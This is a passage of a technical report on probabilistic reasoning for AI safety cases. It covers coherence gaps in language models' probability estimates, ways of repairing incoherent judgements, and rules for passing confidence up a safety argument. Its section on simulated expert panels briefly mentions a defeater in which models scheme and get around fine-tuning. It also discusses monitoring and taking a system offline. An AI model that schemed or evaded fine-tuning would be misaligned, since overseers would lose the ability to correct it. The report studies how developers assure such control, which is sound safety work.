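In one of Potash's items, three sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful, and right 85% of the time, or careless, and right 55% of the time. The model sees their track records and answers five questions in separate sessions:

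- How probable is it that the plant will close?
- How probable is it that one of the sources, a newspaper, is careful?
- How probable is it that the newspaper is careless?
- How probable is closure if the newspaper is careful?
- How probable is closure if it is careless?

The last four answers imply an answer to the first. With the correct values, the calculation is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash calls this figure the decomposition and measures its gap from the direct answer in log-odds. If a model gave the correct values for the last four but answered 0.40 to the first, the gap would be 0.41. Near a probability of 0.5, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

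Other items covered machine faults, the effects of a treatment, and compound claims that are true only if all their subclaims are. Some items gave every probability as a number, and others used words such as "usually". All seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts.

Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors in the direct answer (Spearman rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the gap was above 0.5 as when the gap was at most 0.1. This relationship is partly arithmetic, because the gap cannot exceed the sum of the two answers' errors. A gap of 1, for example, means that at least one answer is wrong by 0.5 or more.

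A small gap between a model's direct probability and the one its other answers imply is less informative than a large gap, because both numbers can be wrong in the same direction. Even when the gap was at most 0.1, the direct answers were wrong by 0.21 to 0.41 log-odds on average, although some of that error depends on what number "usually" stands for. In a safety case, a large gap for the top claim is a good reason to re-examine the evidence, but a small gap only weakly supports either number.

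### Rewording noise and persistent incoherence

A gap can also arise because a model's answers change with the wording of the question. To test for this, Potash asked 60 of the items in three wordings each. If an item's gaps are +0.3, 0 and −0.3, the answers are unstable but show no consistent conflict. If all three gaps are +0.3, the conflict doesn't depend on the wording.

Potash estimates the variance due to rewording, σ², from the differences between wordings of the same item. The persistent gap then comes from this formula:

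(persistent gap)² = average over items of (mean gap across wordings)² − σ²/3

The last term removes the noise that remains after averaging three wordings. If the result is negative, the persistent gap counts as zero. The table gives the results in log-odds:

| Model | Average gap | Rewording noise | Persistent gap (95% interval) | Correlation of gap with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.62 |
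| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.49 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.40 |

The persistent gap can exceed the average gap because squaring gives large conflicts extra weight. DeepSeek V4-Pro, for example, was almost exactly coherent on most items but consistently incoherent on a few.

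Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but their conflicts need different treatment. GLM's are mostly noise, and averaging three wordings would reduce that noise from 0.53 to about 0.31. Gemini's mostly remain however many times the questions are repeated. Projecting a single set of answers treats both kinds of conflict alike, so it could change a number to fit an answer that another wording would have reversed. It makes sense to average over several wordings first and then repair only the conflicts that remain.

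No fixed correction would remove the persistent part, because it varied from item to item. The small overall tendencies also differed in direction, with Haiku's direct answers averaging 0.14 above its decompositions and Gemini's averaging 0.11 below. More reasoning did not improve coherence either. GPT and Opus were the most coherent models and used only 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, compared with about 16,900 for DeepSeek. When a model reasoned for longer about one wording of a question than another, its answers were no more coherent.

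The gaps were largest for compound claims described in words, averaging 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. No model's average gap exceeded 0.055 on fault and source items that gave every number. Safety cases are more like the compound claims, since their top claims depend on many subclaims and much of the evidence is verbal.

### Which of two conflicting answers is worse

When a model's direct answer and its decomposition differed by more than 0.5, the more accurate one varied by model, so a gap alone does not show which answer is wrong. Gemini's decompositions were more accurate, with an average error of 1.25 log-odds against 1.68 for its direct answers. Direct answers were more accurate for Haiku (0.89 against 1.41) and DeepSeek (0.75 against 1.09). Grok's decompositions were slightly better, GLM's two answers were equally bad, and GPT and Opus had too few large gaps to compare. Over all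 items, the decomposition was closer to the truth only 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model.

Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, found a sharper contrast between two models designed to choose from a list of options. One task was to sort customer requests into 150 specific types, grouped into ten broad categories. Each model chose a type directly, and Joy also calculated a choice from the model's separate answers about the categories and the types within them. The calculated choice was 22.9 percentage points less accurate than the direct one for one model, Jev, and 21.3 points more accurate for the other, Laya. It was also less accurate for Jev and more accurate for Laya on two other data sets. On one of these, Laya's accuracy rose by 9.2 points, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy also rose, from 0.046 to 0.124.

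Neither Potash nor Joy projected the conflicting answers, but their results show that an equal compromise ignores which judgements are usually less accurate. In the running example, projection raises C and lowers A and B whether the direct judgement of C or the judgements of the subclaims are usually worse. C should probably move more if the assessor's errors resemble Gemini's, and less if they resemble Haiku's. A developer could check which pattern the assessor follows by testing it on similar questions with known answers.

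Potash's design would also have to change before the accuracy guarantee could apply. The decomposition multiplies probabilities by conditional probabilities, and the coherent combinations of such answers do not form a convex set, which the guarantee requires. Asking for the probability of "the plant will close and the newspaper is careful" would avoid this, because every answer would then be an unconditional probability.

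### Claims close to certainty

Most of these experiments used events with known outcomes and probabilities far from 0 and 1. Potash kept only items whose main probabilities were between 0.1 and 0.9, because near the extremes even a careless model would look coherent. The analysis also counted any answer above 0.99 as 0.99, so it treated 0.99 and 0.9999 as the same answer, although 0.99 leaves a hundred times as much doubt.

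Showing that a repair improves accuracy takes many outcomes when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Suppose an assessor gives 0.99 to many similar claims, a repair lowers this to 0.97, and 97% of such claims are true. The repair is exactly right, but it improves the expected Brier score by only 0.0004 per claim, and the improvement on a single claim has a standard deviation of about 0.007. The average improvement would take nearly 1,200 independent outcomes to reach two standard errors. A repair that correctly lowered 0.70 to 0.50 would need about 100.

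A safety case's top claim has at most one outcome, and sometimes none. If a developer decides not to release a system, nobody learns whether the release would have been safe. The logical links between its claims are also less certain than those in the human experiments, because they often depend on a sideclaim that somebody has to judge. In the experiments, the link between "A and B" and its parts was true by definition.

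A developer could still test repair on subclaims that are settled within weeks, such as whether testers will get past a safeguard in a given number of hours. Comparing the stated and repaired probabilities with the results would show whether repair improves that team's accuracy on such claims. To extend the result to the top claim, the developer would have to assume that the team makes similar errors when it is almost certain, which none of these experiments tested.

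## How weights change the repaired numbers

So far, projection has penalised equal changes to any two claims' probabilities equally. But assessors are rarely equally sure of all their numbers, and Potash's results suggest that the less accurate of two conflicting answers varies from one assessor to the next. Weights let the repair reflect such differences by setting the size of the penalty for moving each claim's probability. They differ from the hazard weights in some safety arguments, which divide the total risk among parts of a system.

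### Dividing one conflict among weighted claims

Let x_A and x_B be the reductions in A and B, and x_C the increase in C. Projection with weighted squared distance minimises

w_A x_A² + w_B x_B² + w_C x_C²

and in the running example the three changes must still total 0.15. Moving a claim a little further raises the cost at a rate of 2wx. As in the unweighted repair, this rate must be the same for all three claims at the minimum, so each claim moves in inverse proportion to its weight:

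x_i = 0.15 × (1/w_i) ÷ (1/w_A + 1/w_B + 1/w_C)

Only the ratios between weights matter, so doubling all of them changes nothing. With a weight of 1 on A and B and w on C, the repaired value of C is

0.70 + 0.15/(2w + 1)

| Weight on C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely large | 0.875 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
| 4 | 0.883 | 0.833 | 0.717 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.850 | 0.750 |
| 0.25 | 0.925 | 0.875 | 0.800 |
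| Close to 0 | 0.950 | 0.900 | 0.850 |

All five rows are coherent. If a developer needs C to reach 0.80, the equal-weight repair falls short by 0.05, but reducing C's weight to 0.25 is enough to meet that threshold without any change to the assessor's numbers or the evidence.

The extreme rows match things people already do. An extremely large weight on C keeps the direct judgement and resolves the conflict by changing only the subclaims. A weight close to zero discards the direct judgement and calculates C from the subclaims. Brown and Lindley (1978), in *Reconciling Incoherent Judgments (RIJ)*, report that some decision analysts routinely discard the direct judgement because they consider numbers from a detailed breakdown more valid. Others collect only as many numbers as their model needs, so no conflict can appear.

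Brown and Lindley describe a US defence official who had to estimate in 1977 how many Soviet soldiers were under arms in Eastern Europe. One method was to multiply the number of installations by the number of soldiers at each, another was to update a thorough count from the previous year, and a third was to scale up a reliable figure for one part of Poland. The three breakdowns gave quite different answers, and a rule that favours breakdowns over direct judgements was no help in choosing between them. Brown and Lindley conclude that coherence alone is never enough to choose a repair, and that the assessor must also judge how good each number is.

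### Weights hidden in the layout

The layout of the form sets weights even if the assessor never mentions them. If the form lists A twice under two wordings, any change to A counts twice as much, and C rises to 0.76 instead of 0.75. If it lists C twice, C rises only to 0.73, as it did in the earlier example when the form asked separately for the probability that C is false.

Duplicates are fairly easy to find and delete. Splitting a claim has a similar effect but is harder to call a mistake. Suppose A is the conjunction of two narrower claims, each with a probability of 0.975. If the form lists the two parts in place of A, lowering each part by 0.05 can lower A by 0.10, and the sum of squared changes is 0.005 instead of 0.01. A is then easier to move, so C rises less. If the form keeps A as an intermediate claim above its two parts, lowering A means lowering the parts as well, so A becomes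 harder to move.

| Claims on the form | Repaired C |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.750 |
| A twice, B, C | 0.760 |
| A, B, C twice | 0.730 |
| Two parts of A, B, C | 0.738 |
| A and its two parts, B, C | 0.756 |

The last two layouts express the same argument with the same opinions, and a safety engineer could defend either. A writer who splits one subclaim into many small ones, perhaps to be thorough, makes the top claim's probability harder to raise. Explicit weights can cancel this effect. In the fourth layout, giving each part of A a weight of 2 restores the original repair.

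### Weights from the amount of evidence

The simplest reason to give a claim more weight is that its reported probability is based on more evidence. Hess and Levine extend their trial-counting argument for swapped KL to experts who saw different numbers of trials. In that case, the coherent probabilities that make the reports most likely are the ones that minimise swapped KL distance with each event weighted by its number of trials.

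If the event has probability q and the expert saw it occur in k of n trials, the likelihood of that report is proportional to qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Up to an additive constant, its logarithm is −n times the swapped KL distance between q and the reported frequency k/n. Maximising the total log-likelihood therefore minimises the weighted distance.

In the running example, where each claim had 20 trials, the repair set C to 0.770. If A's 0.95 came instead from 190 successes in 200 trials, the repair would set A to 0.948, B to 0.834 and C to 0.782. Almost all of the adjustment would then be to B and C.

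The theorem assumes that the trials measure the claim itself. Two hundred successful drills of an emergency shutdown are strong evidence about drills, but if staff behave differently in a real incident, more drills will not reduce the resulting error. An assessor who sets the weight at 200 would then be treating a systematic error as random noise. For most safety claims, the number of trials overstates what the assessor knows, and someone has to judge by how much.

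### Weights from the size of an assessor's errors

Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, base weights on the errors a person makes when stating a probability. They compare the assessor to a surveyor whose measured angles and distances do not fit any real triangle. The surveyor assumes that a true triangle exists, judges how accurate each instrument is, and calculates the positions that best explain the readings. Lindley and colleagues likewise assume that a person has coherent underlying probabilities and that putting numbers on them distorts them.

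In their general method, an investigator starts with a prior distribution over the person's underlying probabilities, adds a model of how the stated numbers differ from them, and applies Bayes' rule. The method simplifies if the prior is nearly flat and the errors are independent and normally distributed. The best coherent numbers then minimise the weighted squared distance from the stated numbers, where each weight is one divided by the variance of that number's error. Using equal weights assumes that all the errors have the same variance.

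A subject studied by Lindley and colleagues gave probabilities for five categories of his own eventual cause of death, and they added up to 0.83. An equal-weight repair adds 0.034 to each. To estimate the variances, the researchers asked him for a range around each number and treated the widths of the ranges as proportional to the standard deviations of the errors. Categories with wider ranges therefore received more of the missing 0.17.

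An assessor can do the same in the running example. Suppose the ranges are 0.93 to 0.97 for A, 0.85 to 0.95 for B and 0.60 to 0.80 for C. The half-widths are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, so the variances are in the ratio 4 : 25 : 100, and the repair divides the 0.15 among the claims in that ratio. The repaired numbers are 0.945 for A, 0.871 for B and 0.816 for C.

A safety reviewer should worry that stating more uncertainty about C raised its probability from 0.75 to 0.816. This happened because the method adjusts vague judgements more than precise ones. People who suspect that a system is unsafe for reasons they can't yet specify will usually state wide ranges, so the method heavily discounts their warnings. This weighting is correct if the ranges describe the actual errors, but a narrow range on a subclaim may only mean that the assessor has not thought of the ways the subclaim could be wrong.

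Brown and Lindley instead suggest asking how far each number would be likely to shift if the assessor thought about it for longer. Stable numbers get high weights. The probability that a coin lands heads is very stable at 0.5, whereas the probability that a drawing pin lands on its head could change a lot as the assessor thinks of new ways to approach it. They admit that the reasons for minimising changes to stable numbers are not fully worked out.

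Lindley and colleagues also show that the choice of distance itself weights the judgements. They often measure errors in log-odds, partly because they think people judge probabilities near 0 and 1 more precisely, in absolute terms, than probabilities near 0.5. For small changes, minimising squared changes in log-odds is the same as weighting squared changes in probability by 1/(p(1 − p))². In the running example, those weights are about 443 for A, 123 for B and 23 for C, which would raise C to about 0.82. The two KL distances weight the judgements less unevenly. For small changes, they act like squared distance with weights proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), or about 21, 11 and 5. An assessor who adds explicit weights to a logarithmic distance should therefore check that they aren't counting the same reason twice.

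### When errors go together

Someone who overestimates the probability of one claim may well overestimate the others, because the same optimism or overlooked fact affects them all. Separate weights cannot represent these shared errors, so Lindley and colleagues replace them with the inverse of the errors' covariance matrix. The covariance matrix lists each error's variance and how each pair of errors varies together. Statisticians call this method generalised least squares, and forecasters use it to make regional forecasts add up to a national one.

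For a single broken constraint, the solution has a simple form. Let e_A, e_B and e_C be the errors in the stated numbers, and let E = e_A + e_B − e_C be their combined effect on the constraint. The repair lowers each claim by

0.15 × Cov(e_i, E) ÷ Var(E)

where a negative result means that the claim rises. This is the best linear estimate of each error, given that the combined error is 0.15. If the errors are independent, the formula again divides the conflict in proportion to the variances.

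Suppose all three errors have the same variance and every pair has correlation ρ. Then C rises by 0.15(1 − 2ρ)/(3 − 2ρ), while A and B each fall by 0.15/(3 − 2ρ).

| Correlation ρ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.850 | 0.750 |
| 0.25 | 0.890 | 0.840 | 0.730 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
| 0.75 | 0.850 | 0.800 | 0.650 |

When the correlation between the errors is above 0.5, the repair lowers the top claim, C. The conflict is evidence that the assessor has overestimated A and B, and if the errors are strongly enough correlated, C is probably too high as well. The repair can therefore lower C without a separate rule against raising it.

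Correlation between errors can also reverse the direction in which the repair moves a subclaim. If we treat the half-widths from the earlier example as standard deviations and assume a correlation of 0.5 between the errors in A and C only, the repair raises A from 0.950 to 0.958 and C to 0.824. C has by far the largest standard deviation, so the conflict most likely arises because C is too low, and the positive correlation means that A is probably too low as well.

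Lindley and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion about correlation. In their example, someone puts the probability of a US energy crisis within ten years at 0.70, but at 0.50 if new methods of using solar energy appear and 0.80 if they don't. The person considers both cases equally likely, which implies an overall probability of 0.65. The repaired value is 0.67 whether the errors are independent or every pair has a correlation of 0.5. Only its precision (one divided by the variance) changes, from three times that of each stated number if the errors are independent to one and a half times if they are correlated.

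They take this as a sign of a general tendency, but their example gives all the errors equal variances. If the direct judgement's error had three times the standard deviation of the others, the same correlations would give 0.644, which is below both of the numbers being reconciled. In the running example, even equal variances do not keep the result between the two numbers.

Correlations are also hard to obtain. Lindley and colleagues suggest asking the assessor for the range around one number while treating another as fixed, then comparing the width of that range with the width of the ordinary one. They concede that this may be too demanding and suggest asking only for upper and lower limits on the correlation. For a safety case, limits of 0 and 0.75 would put C between 0.65 and 0.75.

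As with separate weights, the repair is guaranteed to lower a penalty only if that penalty uses the same covariances. The ordinary Brier total can rise. With a correlation of 0.75, it rises from 0.103 to 0.185 if all three claims are true.

### The assessor's opinion and the state of the world

Even with perfect weights, Lindley and colleagues' method estimates only what the assessor really thinks. A decision-maker usually wants to know how probable the claim is, and the assessor's opinion is just evidence about that. Lindley and colleagues call estimating the assessor's opinion the internal approach, and estimating the claim's probability the external approach.

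The internal and external approaches can give very different results. Suppose a person gives an event 0.6 and its negation 0.3. In one of Lindley and colleagues' calculations, the internal approach gives the event 0.65. In the external approach, the investigator starts at 0.5 and believes that this person's underlying log-odds average +1 when such events are going to happen and −1 when they are not. Answers like these are then much more likely if the event is going to happen, so the investigator's probability rises to about 0.77.

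In an extreme case, a weather forecaster always says 0.6 before rainy days and 0.4 before dry ones. These forecasts are coherent, so there is nothing to repair, but anyone who knows the forecaster's record can be certain of rain on hearing 0.6. The external approach needs this kind of information about how an assessor's numbers relate to outcomes, and no projection contains it. Few safety assessors have such a record for claims like the top claim.

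Lindley and colleagues acknowledge that the internal approach has its own difficulty. The judgements about errors also come from a fallible person, so they may be incoherent too. Repairing them would require judgements about their errors, and so on without end. Lindley and colleagues stop the regress by assuming that the investigator is coherent. They argue that this is reasonable if a person who makes careless first estimates can correct them later with pencil and paper.

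Lindley and colleagues accept that asking the assessor to revise conflicting numbers will often work, but they think an explicit model directs attention to the information needed to resolve the conflict. One set of judgements about errors can also serve for a whole series of problems, so in a safety case with dozens of claims, the model has a real advantage over settling each conflict separately.

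### Evidence on weighting judges

Most experiments on weighting have varied the weights between people rather than between claims. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, used nearly half a million probability estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 judges. They applied the coherent approximation principle to all the estimates, giving more weight to more credible judges. They measured credibility in two ways, by how coherent a judge's own estimates were and by how close those estimates were to the consensus. Both weighting schemes gave significantly more accurate forecasts than the unweighted method and took about as long to run.

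Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, tested the idea on general knowledge. Fifty-eight psychology students judged the probability of four related statements on each of 60 topics. For the first moon landing, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that either Armstrong or Aldrin was. Thirty students saw the related statements spaced far apart among other topics, and the other 28 saw them one after another.

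In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) reanalysed those answers together with data from 2,858 people who had worked on statistical problems. They first repaired each person's answers, so that any further gain would come from the weights alone. They compared three ways of turning a person's squared-distance incoherence into a weight. The exponential method shrinks the weight by a constant factor for each added unit of incoherence. The linear method compares each person with the least coherent member of the group, who gets no weight. The rank method, which comes from Fan and colleagues' *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (2019), uses only how people rank by coherence.

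All three methods have a setting, β, that controls how strongly they favour coherent people. The next table shows each judge's share of the total weight in a group of three whose incoherence scores are 0, 0.1 and 0.2:

| Method | β | Score 0 | Score 0.1 | Score 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 37% | 33% | 30% |
| Exponential | 10 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Linear | 1 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Linear | 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0% |
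| Rank | 1 | 55% | 27% | 18% |
| Rank | 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | about 0% |

Collins and colleagues found that coherence weighting improved accuracy on both kinds of task, but the most extreme settings sometimes reduced it. Extreme settings put almost all the weight on one or two people, which loses the benefit of averaging many judgements.

They propose two explanations for the gains. On statistical problems, the right answer requires combining numbers by the rules of probability, so incoherence directly causes error. On general-knowledge questions, coherence is only a sign that a person knows the answer. Someone who is sure that Armstrong was first on the moon will easily give consistent answers about Aldrin. Coherence is a weaker sign of knowledge when the questions make it trivial, because people can then be coherent without knowing the answer.

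Coherence on one task was also a poor predictor of accuracy on another. A developer who measures reviewers' coherence on practice questions about the weather would therefore learn little about whose estimates of cyber risk to trust.

### Weighting people and weighting claims

An assessor cannot learn from these results how to weight claims. A weight on a person multiplies the penalty for changing every number that person supplied. If one person supplied the whole list, the weight has no effect, because only the ratios between weights matter. In the running example, the repaired probability of C is 0.75 regardless of the author's credibility.

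Claims are weighted relative to one another, and their probabilities may all come from the same person. Someone can be very reliable about whether a monitoring system works and poor at judging whether a whole deployment is safe. The credibility scores in the study of 16,000 judges cannot capture this difference because each score applies to everything a judge said.

Weights on people and weights on claims are equivalent when each person judges one claim. If three people each judge one of A, B and C, a weight of 0.25 on the person who judges C is also a weight of 0.25 on C. But coherence weighting can't be used in this case, because it needs at least two logically related judgements from each person.

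When several people judge all the claims, coherence weighting can suppress the judgement a safety team most needs. In the earlier pooling example, one reviewer gave C 0.70 and the other gave it 0.80. Only the first was incoherent, so the linear method gives that reviewer no weight and the pooled value of C rises from 0.75 to 0.80. But the lower number may reflect a danger that no subclaim covers. Weighting by closeness to the consensus can also suppress the judgement of the only reviewer who notices a problem.

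Coherence weighting is also easy to game. A reviewer who knows about it can calculate C from A and B instead of judging it separately, and will then get a perfect coherence score. The team would lose an independent judgement of C that could have revealed a conflict.

### Setting weights before the numbers arrive

Because C can be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.85, someone who already knows the stated numbers and the threshold can choose weights that give the decision they want. They may do this in good faith, since a developer who hopes to release a system will find it natural to think that the reviewer's low number was the careless one. The team should therefore write down the weights, the distance and the list of claims before anyone states a probability. It can still correct a mistake later if it records the reason and reports both results.

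The team should justify the weights by how each number will be produced, such as how many relevant tests support it, how well its assessor has judged similar claims, and whether one person will supply several of the numbers. If one person will, the team should also set a range for the correlation between the errors in those numbers, since assuming zero correlation favours a higher value for C.

These reasons will rarely justify a precise weight. Suppose the team thinks equal weights are about right, but each could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The repaired value of C is lowest, at 0.717, when its weight is 2 and the others are 0.5. It is highest, at 0.80, when its weight is 0.5 and the others are 2. Correlated errors would extend this range downwards.

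It also helps to report the weight at which the decision would change. With weights of 1 on A and B, C reaches a threshold t between 0.70 and 0.85 when its own weight is at most

½ × (0.15/(t − 0.70) − 1)

For a threshold of 0.76, this is 0.75, so slightly favouring the subclaims over the direct judgement is enough to pass. For a threshold of 0.80, it is 0.25, and the developer would have to argue that the direct judgement's error has at least four times the variance of each subclaim's error. A reviewer can challenge that argument more easily than a single repaired number.

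## How safety cases pass confidence from subclaims to the top claim

The weight given to a direct judgement of the top claim matters only if someone asks for that judgement. Safety engineers who put numbers on a case usually calculate confidence in the top claim from the lowest claims instead. This leaves no direct judgement for the calculated figure to conflict with, but it also loses any information that judgement would have added. The calculated figure also depends heavily on the rule for combining subclaims.

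### The product rule and the sum of doubts

Two simple rules come from Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and assessing safety cases. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), they calculate probabilities only for arguments that reviewers have already judged logically sound.

The product rule multiplies the confidence in the subclaims:

conf(parent) = conf(subclaim 1) × … × conf(subclaim n)

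If the subclaims are independent, this is the probability that all of them are true. The sum-of-doubts rule adds the doubts instead, up to a maximum of 1:

doubt(parent) ≤ doubt(subclaim 1) + … + doubt(subclaim n)

The running example's floor of 0.85 comes from this inequality. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both rules, but the sum-of-doubts rule holds without it. Under either rule, a sideclaim counts as one more subclaim.

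In the running example, the product rule gives C a confidence of 0.855, and the sum of doubts gives 0.85. The difference of 0.005 is the chance that A and B are both false if they are independent. This difference grows as the doubts grow.

Both rules give the probability that every subclaim is true. This equals the probability of the parent claim only if the parent is false whenever a subclaim is false. If the parent could be true even when a subclaim is false, the calculated probability is too low for the parent, and a higher direct judgement of the parent would not contradict it.

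### What a 95% target requires

Barrett and colleagues applied both rules to the part of their cyber-misuse case about taking a system offline within seven days. That fragment needs seven numbers. Three say how well the evidence supports each subclaim, three cover the sideclaims on those steps, and one covers the sideclaim that joins the subclaims together. If all seven equal p, a target of 95% requires:

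- 7p − 6 = 0.95 with the sum of doubts, so p is about 0.9929
- p⁷ = 0.95 with the product rule, so p is about 0.9927.

Each component therefore needs a confidence of about 99.3%, and the fragment is only a small part of the case. By the same arithmetic, a case with 100 components would need about 99.95% in each. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such figures for claims about the future, such as the claim that executives would shut down a system at a cost to the company.

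The rules also give more thorough cases lower scores, because every added claim that carries some doubt reduces confidence in the top claim. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors correct for this by multiplying in a factor they choose. Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to reproduce or compare.

### Asking language models for the lowest numbers

Barrett and colleagues tried using a panel of 50 simulated experts to estimate probabilities for the lowest claims. All were copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and between them they played 40 roles, such as macroeconomist and technology futurist. Each expert gave a probability, saw a summary of the panel's answers and answered again. The process stopped when the standard deviation across the panel fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds.

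The final figure is a weighted average of the experts' answers, where each expert's weight is one divided by the standard deviation of that expert's answers across rounds. An expert with a standard deviation of 2 points therefore counts five times as much as one with a standard deviation of 10. Brown and Lindley's proposal to favour stable numbers has a similar logic and the same weakness, because stable answers can be wrong. The 50 experts are all the same model, so they are likely to share errors, which no weighting among them can remove.

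On 100 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. Barrett and colleagues then asked it about eight defeaters in a published template for the cyber-misuse case. The panel put the probability of being upheld at 62% to 73% for seven of them, and at 19% for the eighth, which was that models scheme and get around fine-tuning. One would expect developers to deal with most of these defeaters before release, but until then confidence in the affected components could not come near 99.3%.

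This was an early test on a weak model. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) ran panels of five simulated experts on newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. The panels estimated how often a given AI agent succeeds at cybersecurity tasks, using other agents' results. For those two models, the correlations between estimated and real success rates were 0.91 to 0.98, and the average errors were 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Predicting the average of the other results gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

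When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation turned negative on two of the three benchmarks. The panels apparently relied on what they knew about particular systems, and they may know little about an unreleased model. An average error of five points is also about seven times the 0.7 points of doubt allowed for each of the seven components, although errors might be smaller for claims close to certainty.

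*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) combines human and simulated panels. It keeps the same human experts for every number in a risk model, because estimating one number helps with the next. Reusing the experts probably makes the numbers more consistent, but it also makes the errors in them more likely to be correlated.

### Four reasons to split a claim

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025, revised 2026), they object that both rules give very low figures for the top claim and largely ignore the argument's structure. They still require every subclaim to be true before anyone infers the parent claim, but their new method calculates confidence differently depending on why the claim was split.

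In the diversity reading, the subclaims support the same parent by different means. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. The parent is in doubt only if both methods fail. If they fail independently, the probability of that is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so confidence in the parent is 99.5%, higher than in either subclaim.

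Bloomfield and Rushby multiply this by their confidence in the sideclaim that the methods are diverse enough. If that is 90%, confidence in the parent claim drops to about 89.5%. This seems too low, because testing alone already gave 95%. If the sideclaim fails, the assessor loses the benefit of combining the methods but should still have the confidence that the better method gives alone. Using 95% for that case would give 0.90 × 0.995 + 0.10 × 0.95, or about 99%.

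In the partitioned reading, each subclaim covers a separate share of the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which one hazard accounts for 60% of the risk, a second for 30%, and everything else for 10%. If confidence in the three parts is 90%, 95% and 80%, confidence in the parent claim is the weighted average, 90.5%. These weights are shares of the risk and don't determine how far a repair may move a number.

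A weighted average is correct if exactly one of the three situations will arise and the parent claim is that the system will cope with it. If the parent claim is instead that the system can cope with all three, its probability cannot exceed 80%, the confidence in the weakest subclaim. Using a weighted average of the subclaims then gives the parent an incoherent probability, even though nobody judged the parent directly.

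The containment reading applies when one subclaim rules out every concern that the others rule out, and more. The others add nothing, so the parent claim gets the highest confidence among the subclaims. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for such arguments in themselves, but that highest value is a cautious fallback when nobody can show that two diverse methods fail independently.

In the cumulative reading, each subclaim depends on the success of the one before. The parent claim requires all of them, so the calculation multiplies the probability of the first subclaim by the probability of the second given the first, and so on.

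Bloomfield and Rushby compare the calculations for three subclaims with confidence of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80:

| Reading or rule | Calculation | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 0.55 |
| Product | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 0.612 |
| Cumulative | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Partitioned, equal shares | average of the three | 0.85 |
| Partitioned, shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | weighted average | 0.865 |
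| Containment | highest of the three | 0.90 |
| Diversity | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | 0.997 |

The cumulative row uses two extra judgements, 0.89 for the second subclaim given the first and 0.95 for the third given both. Doubt about the parent ranges from 0.45 to 0.003, a factor of 150, from the same three starting numbers. By comparison, the choice between squared distance and the logarithmic distances changed C by about three percentage points in the running example.

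### Detection, revision and removal

Bloomfield and Rushby rework Barrett and colleagues' seven-day claim as a cumulative argument. Its subclaims are that monitoring detects every novel attack within one day, that staff revise the safety case within five days of detection, and that the developer takes the system offline within one day of the top claim becoming false. After they allow for the sideclaims on the evidence, confidence in the three subclaims is 48%, 81% and 56%, respectively.

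The doubts of 52%, 19% and 44% add up to 115%, so the sum-of-doubts rule gives the parent claim a confidence of zero. Multiplying the confidences instead gives 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56, or 21.8%. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the claims about revision and removal already assume that the earlier stages succeeded. The 81% is therefore a probability given detection, and multiplying gives the exact result even though the stages are not independent.

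It is exact for the claim that all three stages meet their deadlines. The parent claim is only that the whole process takes at most seven days, which could be true if detection took two days and revision took three. Barrett and colleagues note that a quicker revision would leave more time for removal. A reviewer who gave the seven-day claim a probability of 40% could be coherent, because some of that probability could come from cases where one stage misses its deadline and the others make up the time.

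For arguments with more complicated dependencies, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a Bayesian belief network, a diagram showing which uncertain quantities influence which others, with a table of conditional probabilities for each. In their example, an incorrect program passes its tests 33% of the time, partly because the standard for judging the results is unreliable. Requiring a specification that testers can check more easily cuts this to 13%. The probabilities are invented, and they value the exercise mainly because it makes people think about how the subclaims depend on one another. Software can't draw such a network from the argument alone, because the argument doesn't record those dependencies.

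### Settling the reading before a repair

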